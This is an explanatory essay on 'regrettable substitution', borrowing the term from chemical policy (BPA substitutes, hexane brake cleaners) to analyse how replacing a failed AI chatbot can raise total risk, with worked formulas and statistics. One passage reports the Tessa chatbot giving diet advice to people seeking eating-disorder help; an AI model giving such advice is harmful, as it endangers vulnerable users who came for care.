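# Regrettable substitution when users and deployers switch AI systems after a failure

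## What regrettable substitution means and what counts as switching an AI system

Regrettable substitution means replacing something known to be harmful with something that proves as harmful or worse, usually because nobody examined the replacement closely. In a hypothetical case, a clinic runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions between appointments. A patient reports that it gave the wrong dose for a common painkiller, a local newspaper prints the story, and within a week the clinic has switched to a rival with no reported errors, but also few users and no outside testing. If the rival gets painkiller doses right but fails to tell people with chest pain to call an ambulance, the clinic has replaced a known fault with a worse one it doesn't know about.

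The incumbent is the chatbot in use when the fault came to light. An alternative is anything that could replace it: another chatbot, a repaired version of the same one, a nurse on the telephone, or no service at all. The trigger is the patient's report. Unequal scrutiny makes the clinic's choice hard. Thousands of patients had used the incumbent and some complained when it went wrong, so the clinic had a list of its failures. The clinic had no recorded failures for the rival, which could mean either that the rival was safe or that nobody had checked it.

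### A term from chemical policy

The term "regrettable substitution" comes from chemical regulation. The National Research Council's *A Framework to Guide Selection of Chemical Alternatives* (2014), a standard American account, defines it as replacing a toxic chemical with another that later proves unsuitable. The new chemical may also turn out to be persistent (lingering in the environment), bioaccumulative (building up in living bodies) and toxic, or it may raise some other concern. In the report's example, n-hexane replaced the solvent methylene chloride in brake cleaners for car mechanics in the 1990s. It cleaned brakes well, but some mechanics exposed to it developed peripheral neuropathy, a form of nerve damage.

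Read strictly, that definition covers even a substitute that does half the damage of what it replaced, as long as it proves unsuitable. *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks* (Jacobs, Malloy and colleagues, 2015) is stricter and describes the aim of the field as avoiding a swap for another chemical "of equal or greater concern". *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks* (Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two, defining a regrettable substitution as one where the alternative later proves equally harmful or introduces new risks. The choice of definition affects whether a switch is judged to have gone wrong. A clinic whose new chatbot makes fewer and milder mistakes than the old one has not made a bad switch. "As harmful or worse" is therefore the better definition for asking whether a switch raised total risk.

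According to the National Research Council, the literature on chemical substitution goes back to the early 1990s, when scientists and regulators in Europe and the United States began to rank chemicals by level of concern. Between 1990 and 2009, at least 18 US states, six counties and six cities passed laws restricting substances such as lead, formaldehyde and bisphenol A (BPA), a plastics ingredient whose replacements later came under suspicion too. Early policies did not always address which alternatives were acceptable or how to evaluate them, which left much of the choice to manufacturers. The Food Packaging Forum explains that manufacturers often move to a similar but less-studied substance because doing so avoids a complex redesign.

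"Regrettable substitution" became the name for the result in the chemical policy debates of the 2000s and early 2010s. In an October 2013 blog post for the Environmental Defense Fund, a US advocacy group, Harvey called "informed substitution" the way to avoid it (*Making regrettable substitution a thing of the past*). Harvey noted that a month earlier, Walmart had become the first retailer to ask its suppliers for informed substitution.

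Informed substitution is a switch made after an alternatives assessment, a structured comparison of possible replacements on hazard, exposure, performance and cost. *Alternative Assessments*, a page the US Environmental Protection Agency had online by 2012, explains that such comparisons can reduce the unintended consequences of moving to a poorly understood alternative that could be more hazardous.

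An assessment of alternatives can still miss harms. Jacobs and colleagues compared 20 published frameworks for such assessments and concluded that the handling of data gaps was an unsolved problem. A data gap is a kind of harm for which nobody has tested the alternative, so it is not evidence that the alternative is safe. Dosunmu and colleagues describe a regulator acting against a well-studied chemical because of one hazard. Industry then picks a replacement tested mainly for that hazard, and the risk moves to a kind of harm that nobody measured. They count this shifting of the burden among the main contributors to regrettable substitution. The clinic could make the same mistake in good faith. It might test the rival on painkiller doses, because the newspaper wrote about those, and learn nothing about how it handles chest pain.

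### Careless switches and unlucky ones

All of these definitions depend on what happens after the switch, so a regrettable substitution may or may not have been a bad decision at the time. A more careful clinic with the same faulty chatbot might put the same 300 questions to the incumbent and the rival, have a pharmacist and a nurse mark the answers, and switch after finding the rival better throughout. If a new drug reaches the market months later and the rival gives dangerous advice about it that the old chatbot would not have given, both clinics have made a regrettable substitution, but only the one that relied on an absence of complaints was careless.

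Bad luck of this kind is fairly common in product design. *Being Concerned with Substances of Concern*, an ethics paper on circular products, points out that even well-intentioned designers cannot predict every harm a material may cause, and that producers often keep what their products contain confidential. A clinic is in a similar position if neither chatbot's developer publishes its test results. A hasty switch can also lead to a safer system by luck, and then nobody has a reason to ask how the choice was made.

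A fair way to judge whether a switch was careless is to ask what the people deciding could have found out beforehand, with effort in proportion to the possible harm. In a 2024 brief on chemical substitutes, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked how to balance the urgency of taking a hazardous chemical off the market against the time needed for an informed choice. Part of the answer is that stopping use of the old product and choosing its replacement are separate decisions. If a clinic has nurses to spare, it can turn off a dangerous chatbot the same afternoon and have them take the questions while it tests replacements, which lets it act quickly without committing itself to an unknown product.

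Regrettable substitution can happen without anyone being careless. Dosunmu and colleagues interviewed 31 people from industry, government, consultancies, universities and elsewhere, and concluded that it is a systemic problem caused by late discovery of hazards, incomplete information and regulators who work in isolation from one another. The researchers acknowledge that interviews with a selected group of volunteers cannot establish how often each cause operates. But their conclusion is plausible, because each buyer can act sensibly on the available data and still choose the option that has been tested least.

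### Models, safeguards and the people who run them

In AI, a model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a patient's question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer builds the AI system, and a deployer is an organisation, like the clinic, that uses it in its own product or work. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep the system from causing harm, whether the developer trains it into the model or someone adds it outside the model as a filter. A jailbreak is an input that a user devises to get past a model's safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose developer releases the weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone with suitable computers can run or alter it.

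An AI system includes the model, the safeguards, the deployer's instructions and the website or app around them. A deployer can therefore change products without changing models, or the reverse. If two vendors sell chatbots that run on the same model, a clinic that moves from one to the other keeps the model's faults and may lose a filter the old vendor built.

Chemists call an alternative that can replace an existing chemical with little redesign a drop-in replacement. *Integrate & balance aspects for safe and sustainable innovation*, a 2025 paper on designing safer products, advises being suspicious of obvious drop-ins because they often belong to the same class of chemicals as the original and may share its harmful properties. Only testing similar AI models can show whether they also share failures.

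### Kinds of switch

"Switching" covers more than a customer cancelling one subscription and buying another. The cases differ in who decides to switch and whether the people affected know about the change.

| Kind of switch | Who decides | What takes the incumbent's place |
|---|---|---|
| A user leaves | The user | Another chatbot, a search engine, a friend, or nothing |
| A deployer changes vendor | The deployer | Another company's system, often inside the same product |
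| A product keeps its name while the model underneath changes | The developer or the deployer | A system that users may take for the old one |
| A regulator or vendor cuts access | The regulator or vendor | Whatever users and deployers can find |
| Software falls back to another model | Whoever set the rule, in advance | A stand-in model, perhaps without notice |
| The task returns to people or stops | Usually the deployer | Staff, or nothing |

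A switch is easiest to overlook when the model changes but the name stays the same. *Changing AI Models in Validated Workflows* (Laurent, 2026) lists three ways this happens: a routine version update, a notice that the vendor is retiring the old model, and a deliberate change of provider. Laurent writes about drug and device companies, which have to document changes to their computer systems, and reports that none of the binding rules on such changes mentions AI models yet. Companies therefore adapt much older rules. The page comes from a vendor in that market, which has an interest in making the problem look large.

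One case from 2023 involved several kinds of switch in quick succession. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) had offered a telephone line and online platform for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* (Wells, 2023) reports that in May 2023 NEDA closed the help line and said that Tessa, a chatbot designed by eating-disorder experts, would replace it. According to *When Chatbots Go Rogue* (White and Gorecki, 2023), Tessa had apparently started as a closed system, and the software developer had added an AI component in 2022. NEDA said that the developer had not consulted it and that it had never authorised the update. Tessa then gave diet advice to people seeking help for eating disorders, and NEDA took it offline.

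If NEDA's account is right, the organisation replaced its help line with a system other than the one it believed it had, so comparing the help line with the experts' original design would have meant assessing the wrong system. By the time Tessa was taken down, the help line had already closed, which illustrates why "nothing" belongs on the list of alternatives. Neither Wells nor White and Gorecki report how many people either service harmed or helped, so the case cannot establish that total risk rose.

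Chemical safety researchers took that view early. *Alternatives Assessment Framework of the Lowell Center for Sustainable Production* (Rossi, Tickner and Geiser, 2006) defines a safer alternative to include "the option of not doing something". The National Research Council's committee was instructed to consider only replacing chemicals with other chemicals. The broader definition is more useful for AI. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the answer to the title's question depends on what would have happened otherwise, and for someone who stops using a chatbot, that may be talking to a doctor or talking to no one.

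### How far the term has reached AI

Ten searches of the web, news, preprints and the medical database PubMed found no writer who uses "regrettable substitution" for replacing one AI system with another. The searches could have missed a blog post, but they would probably have found an established usage.

The two subjects do meet, but mostly elsewhere. GAO describes AI as a tool for chemists, who use it to predict the toxicity of new compounds and to screen candidates for safer substitutes. In writing about AI itself, "substitution" tends to mean machines taking over human work. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) gives a formal condition for when that pays. Let *C* be the cost of having a person do a task and *R* the risk, let *C*′ and *R*′ be the same quantities for an AI agent, and let λ be the weight placed on risk. Replacing the person lowers the risk-adjusted cost only if

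*C*′ + λ*R*′ < *C* + λ*R*.

An AI agent that saves $20,000 a year is thus a bad bargain if its additional risk, once weighted, comes to $25,000. The same reasoning applies to replacing one AI system with another, but the AI risks in the formula are reliability, compliance and reputation, which mostly concern the employer. Regrettable substitution covers harm to everyone affected.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes something closer to regrettable substitution. It warns that firms see AI reproduce the visible products of a job, mistake this for the judgement behind them, and let the human capability erode. These firms are choosing a replacement on one visible property. If the argument holds, the switch is also hard to reverse, because the people who could take the task back may have left by the time the AI system fails.

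The worry about unexamined alternatives has come up in AI policy, though not under the name "regrettable substitution". In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill aimed at the developers of very large models. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) quotes his veto message, in which he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous than the models targeted by S.B. 1047" yet fall outside the bill. Chemical regulation faces the same difficulty when a rule covers one hazard but not its possible replacements. However, Newsom was objecting to the bill's coverage, and he did not predict in that passage that users would move from large models to small ones.

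*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* comes closest to a full analogy. It compares AI with PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals that spread through consumer goods before public science had established the harm. The essay is about slow, cumulative damage and the politics of measuring it, and it does not discuss what happens when people replace one system with another. Calling a change of chatbot a regrettable substitution is therefore an argument by analogy. The essay notes that the analogy is weak in one respect, because the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying and a minor adjustment can alter how safe one is. Unlike n-hexane, which is the same substance in every can of brake cleaner, a chatbot that a clinic tested in March may be a different system by June.

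## Theory: how replacing a failed system can raise total risk

Whether the clinic's switch was regrettable depends on its net risk: the expected harm from the new chatbot, plus the harm of changing over, minus the expected harm from the old one. A chatbot can hurt people in several ways, so each expected harm is a sum. For each kind of harm *i*, let *E* be the exposure, *p* the probability of a failure on each occasion and *s* the severity of the result. With primes marking the alternative, and *K* for the harm of changing over,

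Net risk = Σ *E*ᵢ′*p*ᵢ′*s*ᵢ′ + *K* − Σ *E*ᵢ*p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ.

If the result is above zero, the switch raised total risk.

At the clinic, exposure is the number of questions of a given kind that patients ask in a year. Probability is the share of those questions that the chatbot answers dangerously, and severity is the average damage from one such answer, in whatever unit the clinic chooses. Changeover harm includes patients getting no reply while the system is down, or nurses missing a warning because the new software displays it somewhere else.

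| Harm | Questions a year | Failure rate, old | Failure rate, rival | Severity | Expected harm, old | Expected harm, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong painkiller dose | 2,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Chest pain, no advice to call an ambulance | 100 | 1% | 5% | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | | | | | 40 | 102 |

If switching adds another 3 units, net risk is 102 + 3 − 40 = 65. A clinic that tested only painkiller doses would have seen expected harm fall from 20 to 2.

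The answer depends heavily on the severity figures, which are partly value judgements. With the other numbers fixed, the switch lowers total risk only if a missed emergency is less than 3.75 times as bad as a wrong dose. Exposure can also change with the switch. If the rival is more pleasant to use, patients may ask it questions they used to ask a nurse. If patients stop using chatbots, the total should still include the risks they face elsewhere.

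Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that multiplying likelihood by severity assumes people will keep behaving as before, when companies and users actually adapt to a rule and the harm moves somewhere less visible. The paper offers no data to support this argument. The formula can account for adaptation if it uses the exposures and probabilities that hold after everyone has adapted, but nobody can measure those in advance. A precise risk total calculated before a switch therefore deserves limited trust.

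### Where the risk goes

A single total also hides who bears the harm, which John Graham and Jonathan Wiener tracked in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). In their terms, the target risk is the risk a measure aims to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any new risk it creates. The new risk can be of the same type as the old one or a different type, and it can fall on the same people or on others, which gives four outcomes. The regulatory examples below come from Rascoff and Revesz's *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), and the clinic examples are hypothetical.

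| Outcome | Type of harm | People harmed | Regulatory example | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | A ban on cyclamate sweeteners sent consumers to saccharin, which researchers also linked to cancer | The rival gets painkiller doses wrong too |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | Less chlorine in drinking water means less exposure to a suspected carcinogen but more infection | The rival misses emergencies among the same patients |
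| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Recycling lead batteries moves lead poisoning to smelter workers and their neighbours | Dose errors now fall mainly on patients who write in Spanish |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Fuel-economy rules meant to cut pollution lead to smaller cars that protect people less in crashes | Nurses leave a hospital ward to answer patients' questions, and more ward patients fall |

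A clinic has some chance of noticing the outcomes in the first two rows, since its own patients will complain. The other two are harder to notice because the people who will bear the new risk take no part in the decision, a problem Graham and Wiener call "omitted voice". In *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), a review of their book, Esty found their account of such mistakes convincing. That account includes the influence of recent and visible events. For example, the Exxon Valdez oil spill caused more alarm than coal burning, despite coal's well-documented harm to the air. A newspaper story about a painkiller dose could have the same effect on a clinic.

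A countervailing risk is not by itself a reason to avoid a change. According to Esty, one of the book's case studies compared the cancer risk from contaminants in fish with the protection against heart disease from eating fish instead of fattier food, and found the cancer risk tiny. Another concluded that cutting chlorine would probably cause more harm through infection than it would prevent by reducing cancer. There may also be a way to reduce both risks, which Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, calls a "risk-superior" move. For example, the clinic could keep its old chatbot but send every question about doses to a nurse.

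### Side benefits

Rascoff and Revesz, two American legal scholars, objected that this kind of analysis covers side harms but leaves out side benefits, which biases it against regulation. Tighter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, for example, cleaned the air and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. They trace the bias to the method's origins in two periods of hostility to regulation, around Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and the Republican victory in Congress in 1994.

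In their defence, Graham and Wiener argued that side benefits are rarer than side harms. They said that organised groups push risks onto people who have no say, and that no comparable force produces accidental benefits. In their view, officials who noticed that a rule would help another group would either seek that group's support in return or trim the rule. Rascoff and Revesz answered that this argument covers only transfer and transformation, where the risk moves to different people. They added that trimming is often impossible (limits on sulphur dioxide also cut greenhouse gases, and nobody can separate the two effects) and that officials have little reason to try. Rascoff and Revesz have the stronger argument, and even if side benefits were rarer, analysts should still count them.

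Leaving out tasks that the rival handles better can reverse the result. Suppose the clinic's patients also ask 500 questions a year about drug allergies, where a dangerous answer has a severity of 10. The old chatbot fails on 2% of them and the rival on 0.5%, so switching cuts expected harm on these questions from 100 to 25. Including them changes the net risk of switching from 65 to −10, so the switch that looked regrettable would reduce total risk.

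The dispute reached official US guidance in 2023, when Revesz headed the White House office that reviews regulations. A draft replaced "ancillary benefits and countervailing risks" with "additional benefits and costs", on the ground that the difference between direct and indirect effects does not matter for analysis. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market campaign group, objected that an agency must justify a rule by the purpose Congress gave it. That objection concerns legal authority, so it gives a clinic no reason to ignore any effect on its patients.

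It is less clear how often countervailing risks outweigh the gains. Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, admitted that nobody knew, but thought that many or most safety measures work without conspicuous risk shifts. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, reviewed many alleged cases and accepted only a few as real tradeoffs. In many of the others, a safer alternative had been available at the time. Graham and Wiener (2008) replied, in a comment under the same title, that an avoidable risk is still real. They also accused their critics of recommending ethanol to replace the petrol additive MTBE without considering that farmers might clear forests to grow corn for the ethanol.

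Graham and Wiener are right on that point of definition, at least for regrettable substitution, which typically involves an avoidable bad choice. But the review by Hansen and colleagues still matters because it suggests that people can often find a better option if they look for one.

### Counting failures when one system has had more scrutiny

Whipple's essay also contains an early description of unequal scrutiny. It cites William Havender's observation that the leading alternatives to the pesticide EDB might be no safer and that researchers had studied them less.

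Suppose the old chatbot has 50 distinct faults, and years of use and complaints have exposed 60% of them. The rival has 100 faults, and its few users have found 10% of them. Switching therefore moves users from a system with 20 undiscovered faults to one with 90.

| | True faults | Share found | Faults on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Rival | 100 | 10% | 10 |

The rival has twice as many faults as the old chatbot, but its record makes it look three times safer. Because people are six times as likely to find a given fault in the old chatbot, the rival would have the shorter list of known faults even if it had 299 faults. A clinic that knew the detection rates could divide the number of known faults in each system by its rate to recover the true numbers, but it will usually have only a rough idea of how hard anyone has looked. The example also treats all faults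 as equally frequent and serious, which they won't be.

Publicity can widen the gap, since a developer can repair the faults that people report. If the old chatbot's developer fixes all 30 reported faults, 20 remain. If the rival's developer fixes all 10 of its reported faults, 90 remain, or 4.5 times as many. The clinic would then leave the old chatbot just after its most useful round of repairs. This assumes that the repairs work, but they can fail or introduce new faults, and the old record is a poorer guide to a system that has changed. A sensible clinic would retest the repaired version, including on questions that it used to answer correctly.

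### What a clean record can show

Suppose the rival has answered 100 test questions with no dangerous mistakes, while the old chatbot has made 50 in 10,000 answers, a rate of 0.5%. If the rival's true failure rate is *p* and its answers are independent, it has a (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ chance of making no dangerous mistakes on the test. That chance is 61% if the rival fails as often as the old chatbot, and still 37% if it fails twice as often.

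The rule of three turns this reasoning into an upper bound on the failure rate. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for series of more than 30 operations, to surgeons who were claiming complication rates of zero. For the rival, the bound is 3/100, or 3%, which is six times the old chatbot's observed rate. The same kind of bound for the old chatbot is about 0.63%, much closer to its observed rate because the sample is 10,000 answers. The rival would need about 600 clean answers to bring its bound down to 0.5%, and a reliable comparison of two systems can take more.

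The rival's 3%, though, is a pessimistic limit, while the old chatbot's 0.5% is a best estimate, so comparing them doesn't show that the rival is worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people who use the rule of three to compare two treatments may mix methods in this way and reach incoherent conclusions.

Pessimism about a replacement system can also increase risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example from medical testing. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three as a conservative estimate of the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while the paper's best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. The conservative estimate therefore made the disorder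 seem almost three times less likely. A clinic that assumes the worst about every new chatbot may similarly keep one that it knows to be harmful.

### Adding what the clinic already believes

Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the test results with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate as someone would judge it before seeing any results. A convenient choice is the beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) carries the same weight as having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials. After *r* failures in *n* new trials, the expected failure rate is

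(*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

For the clinic, the prior represents experience with comparable systems. Beta(1, 99) would suit a clinic that has seen new medical chatbots fail on about 1% of such questions and gives that experience as much weight as 100 test answers. The expected failure rates are then nearly equal, at 1/200, or 0.500%, for the rival and 51/10,100, or 0.505%, for the old chatbot. If the clinic had instead seen a 2% failure rate, the prior would be Beta(2, 98), and the expected rates would be 1.0% for the rival and 0.51% for the old chatbot.

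| Prior | Typical failure rate | Weight, in trials | Rival, 0 in 100 | Old chatbot, 50 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 10 | 0.09% | 0.50% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 100 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Beta(2, 98) | 2% | 100 | 1.00% | 0.51% |
| Beta(10, 990) | 1% | 1,000 | 0.91% | 0.55% |

Changing the prior hardly moves the estimate for the old chatbot, which rests on many answers, but it changes the rival's estimate by up to a factor of eleven. A hundred clean answers are too few to settle whether to switch, so the choice depends on the prior, and two reasonable people with the same test results can disagree.

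Winkler and colleagues work through a medical case with the same structure. Doctors know that an old contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans, causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues instead use a prior centred on the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is less than five times that rate. They calculate an expected risk of 0.022%.

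With a prior of that kind, however, even a short clean record makes the new product look safer than the old one, because its estimated risk starts at the old product's level and a clean record can only lower it. That may be fair for a new version of a familiar system, but it is too favorable for a chatbot with few users and no outside testing. A clinic would do better to look at how comparable products performed in their first months.

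For a data gap, *n* is zero, so the expected rate stays at its prior value unless the clinic has reason to think that results on one kind of harm carry over to another.

### Picking the best of several

A clinic will probably compare several rival systems and choose the one with the best score, which introduces a further error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value should be expected to fall short of that estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. The top-scoring option tends to be good, lucky, or both, and the luck does not carry over into use.

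Their simplest example, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options whose true value is exactly zero. Each estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it can expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The effect shrinks as the options draw apart in true value. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper, a gap of 1 between the true values still leaves an expected disappointment of 0.54, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. (The original paper had put the first disappointment at 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.)

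Limited testing makes this worse. Among several chatbots of equal quality, the one with the shortest test has the most variable score, so it is the most likely to score highest by luck. It is also the most likely to score lowest, but in that case buyers don't choose it.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected before testing, and to move noisier estimates further. If the true quality of chatbots averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a rival scores 2 on a test with an error of 1, the best guess for its true quality is 1. If it scores 2 on a shorter test with an error of 2, the best guess is only 0.4. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that its writer published a paper with much the same approach a year after Smith and Winkler.

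Selection can distort the old chatbot's score in the other direction. The clinic considers switching because something has just gone wrong, which may partly reflect a run of bad luck, so the weeks around that failure tend to overstate the old chatbot's usual failure rate. The distortion is small if the clinic judges by 10,000 recorded answers, but it can be large if the clinic judges by one bad month. People's reactions to machine error may add to this distortion.

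### When to switch at once

These risks do not justify keeping a system that is badly hurting people. Testing a replacement takes time, and patients who keep using the old chatbot in the meantime bear the harm. When that harm is severe or continuing, it can be right to switch or stop immediately, even if little is known about the alternative.

The break-even point is easy to work out. Let the old chatbot cause *h* units of harm a day. The rival causes *g* a day if it is good and *b* if it is bad, and the clinic puts the chance that it is bad at *q*. A proper comparison would take *T* days, and changing over costs *K*. Over those *T* days, switching now is better than waiting with the old chatbot if

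*g* + *q*(*b* − *g*) + *K*/*T* < *h*,

which means that *q* must be below (*h* − *g* − *K*/*T*) / (*b* − *g*).

In a hypothetical 30-day comparison, switching to a rival system causes 30 units of harm, an average of 1 a day. The rival itself causes 2 units a day if it is good and 26 if it is bad.

| Daily harm from the old chatbot | Switch now if the chance of a bad rival is below |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4% |
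| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 71% |
| 30 | Any chance |

In the last row, the old chatbot does more harm than even a bad rival would, counting the harm from the changeover. The clinic doesn't need to know how good the rival is, because no test result could justify waiting. In the first row, the clinic should wait unless it is almost sure the rival is good. The hard part is estimating *b*, which for an untested system is a guess about the worst that could plausibly happen. A clinic that considers only the harm reported in the newspaper will guess too low.

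The table leaves out the option of turning the chatbot off. Suppose that having no chatbot causes 6 units of harm a day, through delayed answers and extra work for nurses. If the old chatbot causes 10, the clinic should turn it off today. The untested rival is better than no chatbot only if its chance of being bad is below 12.5%. If that chance is between 12.5% and 29%, the rival is better than the old chatbot but worse than having none.

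How good the stopping option is depends on what the deployer has kept: NEDA, for one, no longer had its help line.

Switching is also less risky if the clinic can reverse it. Suppose the clinic watches the rival closely enough to recognise a bad one within ten days, and then turns it off. A bad rival would then cause an average of 12.7 units a day over the 30 days instead of 26, and the clinic could accept a 28% chance of a bad one, up from 12.5%, before stopping became the better choice. This works for faults that show up quickly. If the rival's worst failure is rare, as missed heart attacks would be at a small clinic, ten days without one are weak evidence that the rival is safe.

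## Documented cases from chemicals

Chemical safety records cover enough time to show harms that a ten-day trial would miss. In the four cases below, companies replaced a suspect chemical, and doctors or researchers later found harm, or signs of it, from the replacement. The evidence is uneven. Two solvents caused nerve damage in identifiable workers, while most of the evidence against bisphenol A substitutes comes from tests on animals and laboratory cells.

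### Bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard plastic bottles, line food tins and develop the print on till receipts. In 1993, researchers reported that it leaches out of plastic and acts on cells as the hormone oestrogen does. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* (Rogers, 2021) reports that Canada became the first country to act against BPA when it prohibited the chemical in infants' bottles in 2008. Companies replaced it mainly with bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF), which closely resemble BPA, and labelled products "BPA-free".

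Seven years after Canada's ban, *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 studies of the two substitutes, 17 of which had tested one or both alongside BPA. On average, BPF was 1.07 times as potent as BPA at mimicking oestrogen (range 0.10 to 4.83), and BPS was 0.32 times as potent (range 0.01 to 0.90). Rochester and Bolden concluded that both are as hormonally active as BPA, which the averages support better for BPF than for BPS. However, the averages leave out two studies of receptors on the cell membrane, where BPS matched or exceeded the natural hormone. People were already absorbing both substitutes. One study of 100 American adults found BPS in the urine of 78% and BPF in the urine of 55%.

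A decade later, Srebny, Henneberger and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Beyond Estrogenicity*, exposing human and rat cells to BPA and 26 alternatives. They tested whether the chemicals activated the oestrogen receptor, PPARγ (a receptor linked to weight gain) or a receptor that responds to foreign chemicals. They also tested for oxidative stress, damage to the cell's energy supply and stunted growth of nerve cells.

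Almost any chemical disturbs cells at a dose high enough to start killing them. The researchers therefore calculated a ratio *r* for each effect, dividing the concentration that was toxic to 10% of cells by the concentration that triggered the effect. They converted it to a score,

1 / (1 + e^(5 − *r*)),

which is 0.5 when *r* is 5 and close to 1 when *r* is 10 or more. Adding the six scores gives a total between roughly 0 and 6. A high total means that a chemical has several effects at doses well below those that poison cells outright.

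| Chemical | Potency at the oestrogen receptor (BPA = 1) | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| BPA | 1 | 1.54 |
| BPF | 0.37 | 1.14 |
| BPS | 0.26 | 2.00 |
| BPAF | 15 | 1.82 |
| BP-MIBK | 26 | 1.10 |
| BPS-MAE | 0.026 | 3.59 |
| TMBPF | No activity found | 1.10 |
| TMCD | About 0.0001 or less | 0.02 or less |

The most potent oestrogen mimics shared BPA's core and differed from BPA only around the central carbon atom. BP-MIBK, for example, has one additional propyl group and is 26 times as potent as BPA. Many of the alternatives that lacked this activity activated PPARγ, which BPA did not do below toxic doses. One of them was TMBPF, which its developers had designed for can coatings so that it would not mimic oestrogen.

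BPS and BPF, the two most widely used substitutes for BPA, do not meet Srebny and colleagues' definition of a clearly regrettable alternative. That definition requires a total score at least as high as BPA's and greater overall toxicity to cells, and both chemicals are less toxic to cells than BPA. The researchers still want regulators to treat chemicals with a similar profile the same way as BPA until someone proves otherwise. This is a reasonable precaution, and the European Union already classifies BPS as toxic to reproduction. However, cell tests cannot measure how many people either chemical has harmed.

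### Solvents and nerve damage

Substitute solvents harmed workers. Wilson, Hammond and colleagues (2007) report in *Worker Exposure to Volatile Organic Compounds in the Vehicle Repair Industry* that California's air-quality rules inadvertently created a market for brake cleaners containing hexane, starting in 1990, and for blends of hexane and acetone, starting in 1997. Animal studies suggest that acetone makes hexane's nerve damage worse and longer-lasting. Californians bought an estimated 3.7 million cans of brake cleaner containing both solvents in fiscal year 2000.

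Doctors identified the first cases among mechanics around the end of the decade. *n-Hexane-related peripheral neuropathy among automotive technicians* (2001) describes an investigation of one mechanic with nerve damage and summarises two others. Wilson, Israel and colleagues offered screening to 14 workers at one garage (*Peripheral neuropathy and n-hexane exposure among automotive mechanics*, 2000). Six took part, and one had signs of nerve damage.

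These numbers are small. A later paper, *Hexane exposure and persistent peripheral neuropathy in automotive technicians*, reports tests on 830 technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, which found only limited evidence linking past solvent exposure to lasting nerve problems. But the tests took place years after the exposure, so some nerves may have healed, and the worst-affected mechanics may have left the trade.

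California later decided to phase out three chlorinated solvents in garages because they posed a cancer risk to people nearby and polluted soil and water. Wilson (2001), in *Environmental Regulations and Occupational Hazards in the Automotive Repair Industry*, warned that the 5,000 garages using them might switch to hexane. In Graham and Wiener's terms, that would be a risk transformation, with less cancer among neighbours and more nerve damage among mechanics. None of these studies compares the cancers avoided with the nerve damage caused, so they do not show that total risk rose.

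The evidence against another replacement, 1-bromopropane, is stronger. Companies adopted it partly because of limits on solvents that destroy the ozone layer and partly because they suspected chlorinated solvents of causing cancer. Jacobs and colleagues date its spread to the late 1990s. *Health Hazard Evaluation Report 99-0260-2906* (Harney, Nemhauser and colleagues, 2003) describes four employees of a North Carolina furniture company whom a hospital had treated for unexplained neurological symptoms by April 1999. All four reportedly had raised bromide in their blood, but also arsenic in their urine, which complicated the diagnosis. State inspectors found no evidence of arsenic exposure at work.

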